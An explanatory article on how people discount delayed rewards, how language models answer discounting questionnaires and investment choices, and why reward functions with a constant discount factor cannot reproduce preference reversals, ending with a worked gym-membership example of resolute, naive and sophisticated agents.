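# Training language-model agents to weigh present and future rewards as people do

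## How people choose between sooner and later rewards

Many decisions are between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later. For example, a worker can spend this month's pay or put part of it into a pension. Economists and psychologists call these decisions intertemporal choices. Most people give a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it, which economists call discounting. Many also change their minds as the smaller reward gets closer. They might plan in January to wait for the larger reward, but take the smaller one when it becomes available in June.

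People who build AI systems now have a reason to reproduce this pattern. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer the questions that psychologists put to human volunteers. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for people in experiments, simulated markets and tests of other AI systems. A simulated agent is a program, usually a language model, that is meant to choose as a person or a group of people would. An economist who tests a pension scheme on simulated savers will learn little if those savers never withdraw money early.

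An off-the-shelf language model already resembles people to some extent, but the resemblance is hard to interpret. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, point out that a model may have seen the test questions during training, and that companies train their models towards answers people like. They also describe earlier work in which the internal representations of one large model predicted human choices between gambles poorly. After researchers trained the model further on records of human choices, it predicted them better than traditional psychological theories did, which suggests that the kind of training matters.

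### Rewards, policies and training

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model with a questionnaire in front of it, the situation is the text of the question and the actions are the possible answers, so one policy might give "50 dollars today" a probability of 0.7. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes, and training tries to make the total large. Where there are many steps the total usually carries weights. If r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next and so on, the discounted return is

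r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to give high probability to recorded responses, such as human participants' answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts its policy towards those that earned higher rewards.

The word "reward" has two meanings here. It can mean the payoff in a choice problem, such as the 100 dollars that a person may or may not wait for, or the number that a training algorithm gives to a model. A model that turns down the 100 dollars could well get the highest training reward, if that is what people do. Similarly, the γ in the discounted return is a setting of the training algorithm and need not describe anybody's patience.

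### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight people give to a reward that arrives after a delay of t days, with d(0) = 1. If people value small sums in proportion to their size, x dollars in t days are worth x·d(t) dollars today.

In exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t, so each day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937 as a convenient way to put benefits at different dates on one scale, and warned that it was an arbitrary assumption about how people behave. It still became the standard model in economics.

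Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t days away the weight d(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later, and a larger k means less patience. A reward delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as an immediate one. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued for a curve of this general shape in 1975, drawing on experiments with animals and people. The exact formula comes from later work on pigeons by the psychologist James Mazur.

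A small survey that the economist Richard Thaler published in 1981 shows the appeal of the hyperbolic curve. Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as 15 dollars now. Typical answers were 30 dollars after three months, 60 after a year and 100 after three years. An exponential discounter's answers would all imply the same yearly rate, but these implied rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. A hyperbola fits better, though not perfectly. The k that fits each answer falls by about half, from about 0.011 per day at three months to about 0.005 at three years, while the exponential rate falls more than fourfold.

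Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives weight 1 to the present and βδ^t to every later period. A stream of benefits x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on then has the value

u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …]

where u turns each benefit into a number for how much the person enjoys it. Present bias means that β is below 1, so that everything other than "now" takes an extra cut. With β = 1 the formula is plain exponential discounting again. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote it down in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the generations after it, and David Laibson applied it in 1997 to one person's saving. Economists like it because it bends the exponential model in only one place.

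### A preference reversal, worked through

A person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.013 per day (an illustrative value) would choose 50 dollars now over 100 dollars in 100 days, because the later reward is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 100) = 100/2.3, or about 43.5 dollars, to them today.

If both dates move a year later, the 50 dollars arrive after 365 days and are worth 50/5.745, about 8.7. The 100 dollars arrive after 465 days and are worth 100/7.045, about 14.2, so the person now prefers to wait, even though the amounts and the 100-day gap between them are the same. Choosing the sooner, smaller reward when it is near but the later, larger one when both are far off is called a preference reversal.

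For comparison, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9917 per day also values 100 dollars in 100 days at 43.5.

| Discounter | Sooner reward arrives | Value of the 50 dollars | Value of the 100 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | today | 50 | 43.5 | 50 dollars |
| Hyperbolic | in a year | 8.7 | 14.2 | 100 dollars |
| Exponential | today | 50 | 43.5 | 50 dollars |
| Exponential | in a year | 2.4 | 2.1 | 50 dollars |

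Whatever the value of γ, delaying both rewards equally never changes an exponential discounter's preference between them. If the sooner reward is s days away and the later one comes 100 days after it, the discounter compares 50γ^s with 100γ^(s+100). Dividing both by γ^s leaves 50 and 100γ^100, neither of which depends on s.

The converse holds too. A person who applies the same discount function at every date, and who never reverses for any pair of rewards, must have a ratio d(s + t)/d(s) that does not depend on s. Setting s to zero shows that the ratio has to equal d(t), so d(s + t) = d(s)·d(t), and the only decreasing functions with that property are the exponentials. Robert Strotz drew out the consequence in 1955: people who discount in any other way will make a plan, come back to it later having learned nothing new, and want to depart from it. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.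 (Whether the person sees this coming is a separate matter.)

Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters both reverse their preferences, but at different times. In the example, the hyperbolic discounter switches when the 50 dollars are about 23 days away. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches only when the sooner reward becomes immediately available, because β multiplies both values while both rewards are in the future and so cancels out of the comparison.

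### What people choose

In *Motives of the Will* (1983), George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered students and patients nearly the same choice, between 50 dollars after some delay and 100 dollars after a longer one. Most of them changed their preference as both delays grew. Some who would take 50 dollars in three months over 100 in nine months would wait for the 100 when the dates were twelve and eighteen months. This change is hard to explain with a theory in which only the immediate present is special. It is consistent with the hyperbola, which produces exactly this pair of choices when k = 0.013.

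The most common short test of an individual's patience is a questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby. PhenX's *Monetary-Choice Questionnaire* reproduces its 27 items, each a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Choosing 34 dollars today over 35 in 186 days takes only slight impatience, while choosing 20 dollars today over 55 in a week takes a great deal. Each item has a discount rate, k, at which a hyperbolic discounter would be indifferent between the two sums, and these rates fall into nine levels from 0.00016 to 0.25. A person's score is the geometric mean of the two levels between which they switch from taking the smaller sum to waiting for the larger one.

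The scale covers a wide range, from people for whom a reward takes 17 years to lose half its value to people for whom it takes four days. It is also coarse. Our person with k = 0.013 would take the smaller reward today at the 0.006 level and wait at the 0.016 level, and so would score 0.0098 instead of 0.013. A more serious limit is that the smaller reward is always available today, so the answers can rank people by patience but cannot show a preference reversal. The scoring assumes that discounting follows a hyperbola.

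The test does pick up real differences when it is used to rank people. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel gave choices of this kind to 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age who did not use drugs. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice those of the comparison group. The distribution of k across people has a long tail of very impatient respondents, so *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity* uses the logarithm of k in its scoring.

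Each of Kirby's nine levels has three items, with a small, a medium and a large later reward, so researchers can compute k separately for each size. They do this because people tend to be more patient about larger sums, a pattern called the magnitude effect. Someone may take 500 dollars now over 550 in a year, yet wait a year for 5,500 dollars rather than take 5,000 now. If the value of money is proportional to its amount, no single discount function fits both choices, because the first implies a weight below 10/11 for a year's delay and the second implies a weight above it.

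*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest survey of these patterns, with answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between about a tenth of a typical monthly household income now and 10% more in a year (500 or 550 dollars for Americans). Those who took the earlier sum were then offered 600 and then 750 dollars for waiting, while those who chose to wait were offered 510 and then 505. The researchers used each person's switching point to build further questions. To detect present bias, for example, they moved both dates a year into the future and looked for people who became more willing to wait.

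People in every country discounted later rewards. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), the average was 10.3, with Japan lowest at 7.1 and Argentina highest at 14.1. Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one anomaly, meaning a departure from the standard model. The most common, at 40.1%, was discounting gains more heavily than losses of the same size. The magnitude effect appeared in 13.8% of participants, and the rate for present bias was between these two.

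People in richer countries discounted future rewards less but were slightly more likely to show present bias. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that people in bad financial circumstances may take the sooner money however far off both payments are, so their preference never reverses. That is sensible behaviour under high inflation. A simulated agent with the right average impatience could therefore still have the wrong rate of reversals.

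All of these choices were hypothetical. Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that hypothetical answers resemble real ones, which is reassuring about patience in general. It is less reassuring about present bias, because the theory concerns the pull of a reward that a person can have right now, and a hypothetical reward can't be had at all.

### How firm is the evidence for present bias?

The evidence that people choose inconsistently over time is less firm than textbook accounts suggest, at least for money. *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (Sprenger, 2015) gives several reasons why choices between dated payments are a poor measure of time preference. Someone who can borrow and lend should pick whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, however impatient they are. People also don't necessarily enjoy a payment on the day they receive it, because they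 can spend it when they like and have other money. And participants may doubt that an experimenter will pay them months later, which makes the immediate payment attractive for reasons unrelated to time preference. When experimenters made both payments equally reliable and equally easy to collect, they found quite limited time-inconsistency, on average, in choices over money.

Sprenger also objects that most experiments don't test whether people change their minds. Typically, people answer questions on one day about two pairs of dates, one near and one far. If they are impatient about the near pair and patient about the far one, researchers count that as evidence of inconsistency. But someone whose rent is due this week could give those answers because they need cash now and don't expect to need it next year. When next year came, they would still make the choice they had planned. Showing a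 true reversal requires observing the same person twice, once in advance and once when the sooner date has come. As of 2015, only a handful of experiments had done this.

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had participants decide how to spread tedious work over different dates, then decide again later. Work is useful for this because people can't borrow it or save it up, and the unpleasantness comes when they do it. The researchers also ran a matching study with money. They found very little time-inconsistency for money and substantially more for work. However, the people who behaved inconsistently were only a little more likely to want to bind themselves in advance. According to Sprenger, measured inconsistency explained about 5% of the variation in demand for such commitments.

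*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All came from one experimental method, in which participants divide a budget of money or work between two dates at various interest rates. The average β was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the statistical model. It was 0.98 or 0.99 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort, though the effort figure comes from just 24 estimates in nine studies.

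Researchers also seem to have reported strong present bias more readily than weak. One standard correction for this moved even the effort figure to 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Two other corrections left it between 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues settle on that range. This seems reasonable, but the methods disagree too much to treat 0.9 as a constant of human nature.

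Even if the estimate is taken at face value, a β of 0.9 has only a mild effect. If δ is close to 1, it reverses a choice only when the later reward is less than about 11% larger than the sooner one. For someone to take 50 dollars now over 100 later, β would have to be below one half. The large reversals in the classic questionnaires must therefore come mostly from something other than extra weight on the present, such as hyperbolic discounting, distrust of late payments or difficulty with the arithmetic.

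The experiments may also understate present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide roughly thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect than when it was not. Experimenters often carry out only one of many decisions, drawn at random, which may have weakened the temptation they wanted to measure.

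### Matching a population and matching a person

Because people vary this much, "chooses as people do" can mean three things. Aggregate fit means matching the share of people who choose each option. Fit to the spread means that simulated agents differ from one another as people do, with each agent reasonably steady in its own habits. Individual fit means matching one particular person's choices.

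Suppose half of a population has a discount rate of k = 0.002 and the other half has k = 0.1. If everyone chooses between 50 dollars now and 100 dollars in 100 days, and then between 50 dollars now and 100 dollars in 200 days, only the half with k = 0.1 takes the 50 dollars, and they do so both times. An agent that tosses a coin matches the overall split on each question, but it takes the 50 dollars both times in only a quarter of runs, while half of the people do. A thousand agents, 500 with each value of k, would match both the overall split and how choices differ between people. They still couldn't predict what a particular person will do without information about which half that person belongs to.

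The average discount curve of a group can have a different shape from the curve of every person in it. Suppose everyone discounts exponentially, giving a reward at delay t the weight e^(−λt), and λ varies between people following an exponential distribution with mean k. The average weight is then exactly 1/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbola. A researcher who looked only at this average might build an agent that reverses its preferences as rewards get closer, even though exponential discounters never do.

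Knowing which country a person comes from helps only a little in predicting how they weigh present and future rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues found that differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in discounting scores, and explained only between 2% and 8% of the variation in individual anomalies. Telling an agent to answer as a typical Argentinian therefore gives it only a small part of the information it would need to answer as a particular Argentinian.

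An agent that discounted money by one constant γ, as the discounted return does with rewards, would never change its mind between January and June. Many people do change their minds, though some don't, and people differ widely in how long they will wait. Which training objective, if any, would make an agent behave this way?

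## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards without special training

How much a training method has to correct depends on how language models already choose between sooner and later rewards. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2023, with conflicting results. Some found models less patient than people, while others found them far more patient. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they compared the models with. A more basic problem is that some models hardly take the delay into account, which a single number for patience can hide.

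### From choices to a discount rate

The usual experiment asks a model to choose between two sums of money paid at different times. Suppose the later reward is 100 dollars in 30 days. The experimenter offers 95 dollars today instead, then 90, then 85 and so on, until the model chooses to wait. The sum at which it switches is the indifference point. If that is 72 dollars, a reward 30 days away has 72% of the weight of an immediate one. The experimenter repeats this with other delays to get more points on the discount curve, then finds the k for which 1/(1 + kt) fits them best.

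A single indifference point is enough to calculate the hyperbolic discount rate k. If S dollars today are as good as L dollars in t days, then k = (L/S − 1)/t. Testing whether a hyperbola fits the discounting requires indifference points at several delays.

At k = 0.013, roughly the figure for people who did not use drugs in Kirby's comparison with heroin users, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 72 dollars today. At k = 0.003, it is worth 92 dollars. The difference is larger for a 180-day delay, where the values are 30 and 65 dollars.

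Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question a hundred times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. Most models choose their words partly at random, so an experimenter can count how often a model takes the money today and set the indifference point at the offer where it does so half the time. With the randomness turned off, a model gives the same answer every time, and changing the offer by a single dollar can reverse its choice.

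### Are models more or less patient than people?

The models of 2023 looked impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and more tokens up to three years later, at interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-3.5's chance of waiting depended on the delay but not on the reward, so it was no more likely to wait an extra year for 3,000 tokens than for 1,050. The amounts did affect its choices when both rewards arrived at the same time. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but its discount rates were considerably higher than those in studies of people.

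Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached a similar conclusion with dollars. They offered nine models up to 1,000 dollars now or 1,000 dollars after a delay of between one month and fifty years. They reported that all the models discounted more steeply than people, but this covers only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because the other six had failed a test of basic competence. Four of those six took zero dollars now over a positive sum later, and the other two did not consistently give less weight to longer delays.

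Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave Kirby's 27 questions to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small Alibaba models with about 4 and 8 billion adjustable numbers. They told each model to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The 4B model scored k = 0.0025 and the 8B model 0.0016, about a fifth and an eighth of the human 0.013. A Gemini model and a Claude model also scored 0.0016.

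These results are less contradictory than they look, because the human figures they use are so different. The human studies that Goli and Singh used all gave yearly discount rates below 100%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' human figure is k = 0.013, which means a person would want 5,745 dollars in a year to give up 1,000 now, a yearly rate of about 475%. An agent that wanted 3,000 dollars in a year to give up 1,000 now would have a yearly rate of 200% and a k of about 0.0055. It would be less patient than people by Goli and Singh's standard, but more than twice as patient by Rios-Sialer and colleagues' standard.

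| | Models | Sooner reward | Later reward | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4 | 1,000 tokens in a month | 1,004 to 27,000 tokens, 1 to 36 months after that | Yearly rates below 100% | Less patient than people |
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 to 1,000 dollars now | 1,000 dollars in 1 month to 50 years | A 1991 experiment of the same design | Less patient than people |
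| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 11 to 80 dollars today | 25 to 85 dollars in 7 to 186 days | k = 0.013 | More patient than people |

The size of the sums also matters, because of the magnitude effect, as does the choice of a 35-year-old with a steady income, who may well be more patient than average. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves, because these experiments did not test the same models on the same questions.

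### Do the choices depend on the delay?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured k in a second way. For each of Kirby's questions, they kept the persona (the description of the person the model was to play), today's sum and the delay the same, and raised or lowered the later sum until the model's answer flipped, going up to 20 times today's sum. Qwen3-4B flipped on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 at the flip. This is about seven times its questionnaire score, and by this measure the model is *less* patient than people.

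An agent that ignores the delay altogether could produce such a discrepancy. Suppose it waits whenever the later sum is at least 25% larger. On Kirby's questionnaire, this agent gets k = 0.0039, and all 27 of its answers are consistent with hyperbolic discounting, because the questions with the longest delays also have the smallest increases. For example, $34 becomes $35 in 186 days, while $20 becomes $55 in a week. A rule based only on the increase therefore divides the questions in the same place as a discount rate would.

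Searching for the point where the agent switches between the sooner and later rewards reveals its rule. It always switches when the later reward is 1.25 times today's sum, so its implied k is 0.25/t for a delay of t days, which is 0.036 at 7 days and 0.0013 at 186 days. Qwen3-4B's answers were messier, and there is no reason to think it followed exactly this rule. But a low and fairly consistent k on the questionnaire is not good evidence that a model discounts delayed rewards.

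The results for Qwen3-8B are odd in another way. It flipped on only 8 questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing flip as a sign of extreme impatience, where the model takes today's money even against 20 times as much. That can't be right for all 19 of the other questions, because the model's questionnaire score means that it chose to wait on most of the 27 at the original sums. On several questions it must either have waited at every sum or answered erratically. (In a related run, it chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars when it could have had 54 dollars immediately.)

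A better test varies the delay and the increase separately, as Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did in *Sparks of Rationality*. They offered pairs such as 11 dollars today or 25 dollars in a week, with delays of up to 180 days, and fitted the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where d is the delay between the two payments, r is the premium for waiting (0.25 if the later sum is 25% larger) and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a model discounts at all, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive, so that it requires a larger premium for a longer wait. The formula suits hyperbolic discounting especially well. When the sooner sum is available today, a hyperbolic discounter is indifferent exactly where r = kd, which is a straight line with slope k.

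Most of the open models tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that had looked very patient on Kirby's questionnaire, showed the reverse. It required less compensation for a longer delay, even when it reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern both with and without written reasoning, although its exchange rate between time and money differed between the two.

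Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that a hyperbola fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. This suggests that some of the human pattern comes from ordinary training on text, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants a simulated agent. But a good fit shows only that the answers to one set of questions, averaged over repetitions, fall with delay roughly as a hyperbola does. To treat k as a preference of the model, the same k should also predict its choices when the wording, the order of the options or the method of asking changes. For Qwen3-4B, it does not, even when only the method changes.

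### Deadlines and the order of the options

The order of the options mattered a great deal in another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. They gave 30 models 960 versions of an investment decision between 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in ten years. Most versions told the model to choose whatever was best within a certain period. If that period is one, two or five years, only the six-month payment can arrive in time, so it is the right choice however patient one is.

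Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, chose the payment that could not arrive before the deadline in 47% to 53% of cases. Its answers were highly predictable rather than random, because it nearly always took the option listed first. When the researchers swapped the options, it stuck with the same investment in at most 6% of pairs. The original Qwen3-4B did even worse, choosing the payment that would miss the deadline 55% of the time with a one-year deadline, 82% with two years and 92% with five, as though a longer deadline were a hint to think long-term.

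Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models followed a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", rather than working out which payment would arrive. Their evidence is that these models' choices change abruptly at ten years. But that is when the later payment arrives, so a model that checked the dates correctly would show the same change. Moving that payment to, say, seven years would distinguish between the two explanations.

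When there was no deadline, the order of the options still had a large effect on some of these models. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the ten-year payment when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. The average over the two orders is 62%, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate patience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, choosing the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was second and 17% when it was first.

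Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the most recent models in these studies, depended much less on the order and chose the ten-year payment 94% and 88% of the time. However, most of these choices are weak evidence of patience. A hyperbolic discounter with any k would wait for the 500,000 dollars, because the sum is 25 times larger and the delay only 20 times longer. A discounter with a k below about 0.015 would wait for 300,000 dollars, and the usual k for a person is 0.013. Only the 100,000-dollar version requires much patience, with a k below about 0.0015. Claude Opus 4.7 waited for it in 81% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 62.5%.

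On this question, both models were more patient than k = 0.013 would predict, and many people would be too. That value comes from choices about sums below 100 dollars and delays of about six months at most, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for a 100,000-dollar investment over ten years.

### Personas and written reasoning

Telling a model whom to imitate sometimes produces human-like choices without training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models to answer as a 36-year-old heroin user in treatment. When the models gave one-word answers, this persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both, close to the twofold difference that Kirby and colleagues found between heroin users and other people. The change was roughly the right proportion, but the models' k without the persona did not match people's.

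The effect disappeared when the researchers let Qwen3-8B reason in writing first. It then chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, often explaining that delaying gratification would help with recovery. Someone in a treatment programme might say this, but it is the opposite of what Kirby and colleagues found. The model may have drawn on what people write about recovery, which is a poor guide to how patients make choices about sums such as 30 dollars.

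Written reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B. Even with the ordinary persona, the number of questions on which a larger later sum could change its answer fell from 26 to 10. On the others, it took the money today no matter how much the researchers offered for waiting. For example, it chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week because the money would be available immediately. When the later offer was only 85 dollars, it had mentioned possible inflation, which matters little over a week.

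It is also unclear how far the models' written reasons explain their choices. In one run as the heroin user, Qwen3-4B compared 47 dollars today with 924 dollars in 160 days, argued for taking the money today, and did so. At 925 dollars it gave almost the same argument but chose to wait. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 became more patient when it explained its decisions, though it remained less patient than people. The effect of written reasoning differs between models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

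Direct instructions about patience are not reliable either. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then offered them a choice between about 20 cents in a few weeks and slightly less money sooner. Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, clearly shifted their choices in the instructed direction. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave identical answers in every trial. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and it discounted later rewards more heavily when told to be future-oriented.

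DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient during a national disaster, which seems reasonable. But none of the 12 models changed its choices based on whether it was playing someone in Iran, the United States or Europe. The small sums may partly explain this. Few people would think hard about waiting weeks for an extra cent, so it is not obvious what a convincing Iranian or American answer would have been.

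Goli and Singh ran their experiment in 22 languages and found that the language of the question did affect the models' choices. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, where speakers can talk about the future without a special verb form ("I go to the cinema tomorrow"). Earlier researchers had reported that speakers of these languages save more and plan further ahead. So a model can reproduce the direction of some differences between groups of people even when its overall level of patience is wrong.

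### Changing patience by editing activations

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried a more direct way of controlling patience in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The researchers recorded the activations in layer 26 for 300 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer favoured immediate results and the other favoured long-term ones. They averaged the activations separately for the two kinds of answer, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the difference to length one. The result was a direction, v, that was supposed to represent long-term thinking.

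As the model processed new text, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations h in one layer:

h ← h + αv

A positive α should favour long-term answers, and a negative α short-term ones.

To test this, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to long-term and immediate answers on 20 new questions. The average difference in log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) rose from 0.17 without editing to 1.39 with α = 50 in layer 22, a 3.4-fold increase in the relative probability per token. They also asked the model 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on in a crisis, and had another language model rate the answers from −10 for short-term thinking to +10 for long-term thinking. The average rating rose by up to 2.7 points or fell by up to 5.7, depending on the sign of α. At strengths of 60, the text became incoherent.

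The edit worked best in layers 19 to 22 and only weakly in layer 26, even though a simple classifier distinguished long-term answers from short-term ones best in layer 26. Evidently, being able to detect something in a model's activations does not mean that changing it there will change what the model does.

These results show some control over whether the model talks about resilience or urgent next steps, but they don't show that it acquires a discount rate. Building an agent with k = 0.013 would require finding the α that produces the right indifference points, then checking that the same α works for other sums and delays. It would be surprising if a single push towards the long term could do this in a model that often chooses whichever option it reads first.

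### Does a model change its mind while it waits?

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, had a model choose repeatedly as the later reward came closer. Their experiment imitates the marshmallow test of children's self-control. Each minute for about twenty simulated minutes, the agent could eat a marshmallow for a reward of 1 or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Across 19,200 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite waited to the end in 75.9%, ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%, and ate later in the remaining 11.6%.

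Discounting alone can't explain why an agent would wait at first and then eat. Eating is always worth 1, and waiting is worth 2·d(t), where t is the time left. Under exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, d(t) grows as t shrinks, so an agent that is willing to wait at the start has even more reason to wait afterwards. Chance could explain the later eating, since a probability of less than 1% in each later minute would be enough to produce 11.6%.

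The 75.9% figure mostly reflects the personas the researchers chose. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult, and much higher for agents that were supposed to crave sweets. When the researchers removed the age and the craving from the instructions, almost every agent waited to the end. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision made them slightly more likely to eat. No people took part, so there is no way to tell which of these versions is closest to human behaviour.

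An experiment to find preference reversals would need to offer the same pair of sums at both near and distant dates. Kirby's questionnaire doesn't do this, and Goli and Singh deliberately put the smaller sum a month away to keep present bias out of their results. Tak and colleagues asked some suitable questions, such as a choice between one payment today and another in two weeks, and a choice between the same payments with both delayed by two weeks. But the formula they fitted includes only the gap between the dates, so it predicts the same choice in both cases.

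## Why a reward and a discount factor do not capture a change of mind

People sometimes abandon a plan without learning anything new, but an agent with a reward function and a constant discount factor γ never does. This difference matters less the more freely a designer can choose the rewards, because a contrived enough reward function can make almost any action optimal.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

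How much people care about a future pleasure can depend on its date or on how far away it is. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If that day matters because it is a birthday, its importance stays the same all year, but if it matters less because it is far away, its importance grows as the day approaches.

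If a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is in time, exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a choice between two rewards as time passes. Strotz proved the same for plans that spread spending over many dates.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose weights change with age. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each time k are a constant multiple of its original ones:

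dₖ(t) = αₖ·d₁(t) for every date t from k onwards

This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number can't change which plan is best. To show that it is necessary, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent choose between two rewards at different dates, sized so that it is indifferent between them at time 1. If it were not also indifferent at time k, a small enough change to one reward would make it prefer one reward at time 1 and the other at time k. So the agent must give any two dates the same relative weight at both times.

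Some non-exponential discount functions pass this test because the weight they give a reward depends on its date. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, is time-consistent. An agent that gives a reward at date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1 and t counted from the start of the agent's life, is also time-consistent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this second function as an effective way to discount, since the agent looks further ahead as it ages and still keeps to its plans.

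A hyperbola measured on a single day therefore does not prove that someone will change their mind. Take the person with k = 0.013, who would take 50 dollars today but would wait for the 100 if both payments were a year later. When the year is up, this person will take the 50 dollars if the weights depend on the delay, but will still wait if the weights depend on the calendar date. Their answers today are the same in both cases, which is why Sprenger wanted experimenters to observe the same person twice. Likewise, a well-fitting k does not determine what a simulated agent will do as the days pass.

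### The gym example

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of an agent that abandons its plan. The agent can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1. At the next step, a member can go home for 0, or exercise for −16 and receive 30 one step later. A reward t steps away is weighted by d(t) = 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per step.

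Before joining, the agent values the plan of joining and exercising at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

This is better than going home at once, which is worth 0, or joining and then going home, which is worth −1. But after joining, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is worth 0. The agent has learned nothing new, and the fee is already paid whatever it does. What has changed is the weight of the benefit relative to the effort. Exercising is worthwhile only if the benefit has more than 16/30, or 53%, of the weight of the effort. Before joining it has 67% (a third against a half), and afterwards only 50%.

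The agent's earlier and later preferences disagree, so it is unclear what the agent should do now. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that handle the disagreement differently.

A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. It joins and later exercises, although by then it would prefer to go home.

A naive agent makes a new plan at every step, based on its current preferences, and assumes that it will follow that plan. For example, it joins a gym because it expects to exercise, but later makes a new plan and goes home instead.

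A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given. It predicts that it would not exercise as a member, so joining would only cost it the fee, and it goes home at once.

| Agent | Joins | Exercises | Value of the outcome, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | yes | yes | 1 |
| Naive | yes | no | −1 |
| Sophisticated | no | no | 0 |

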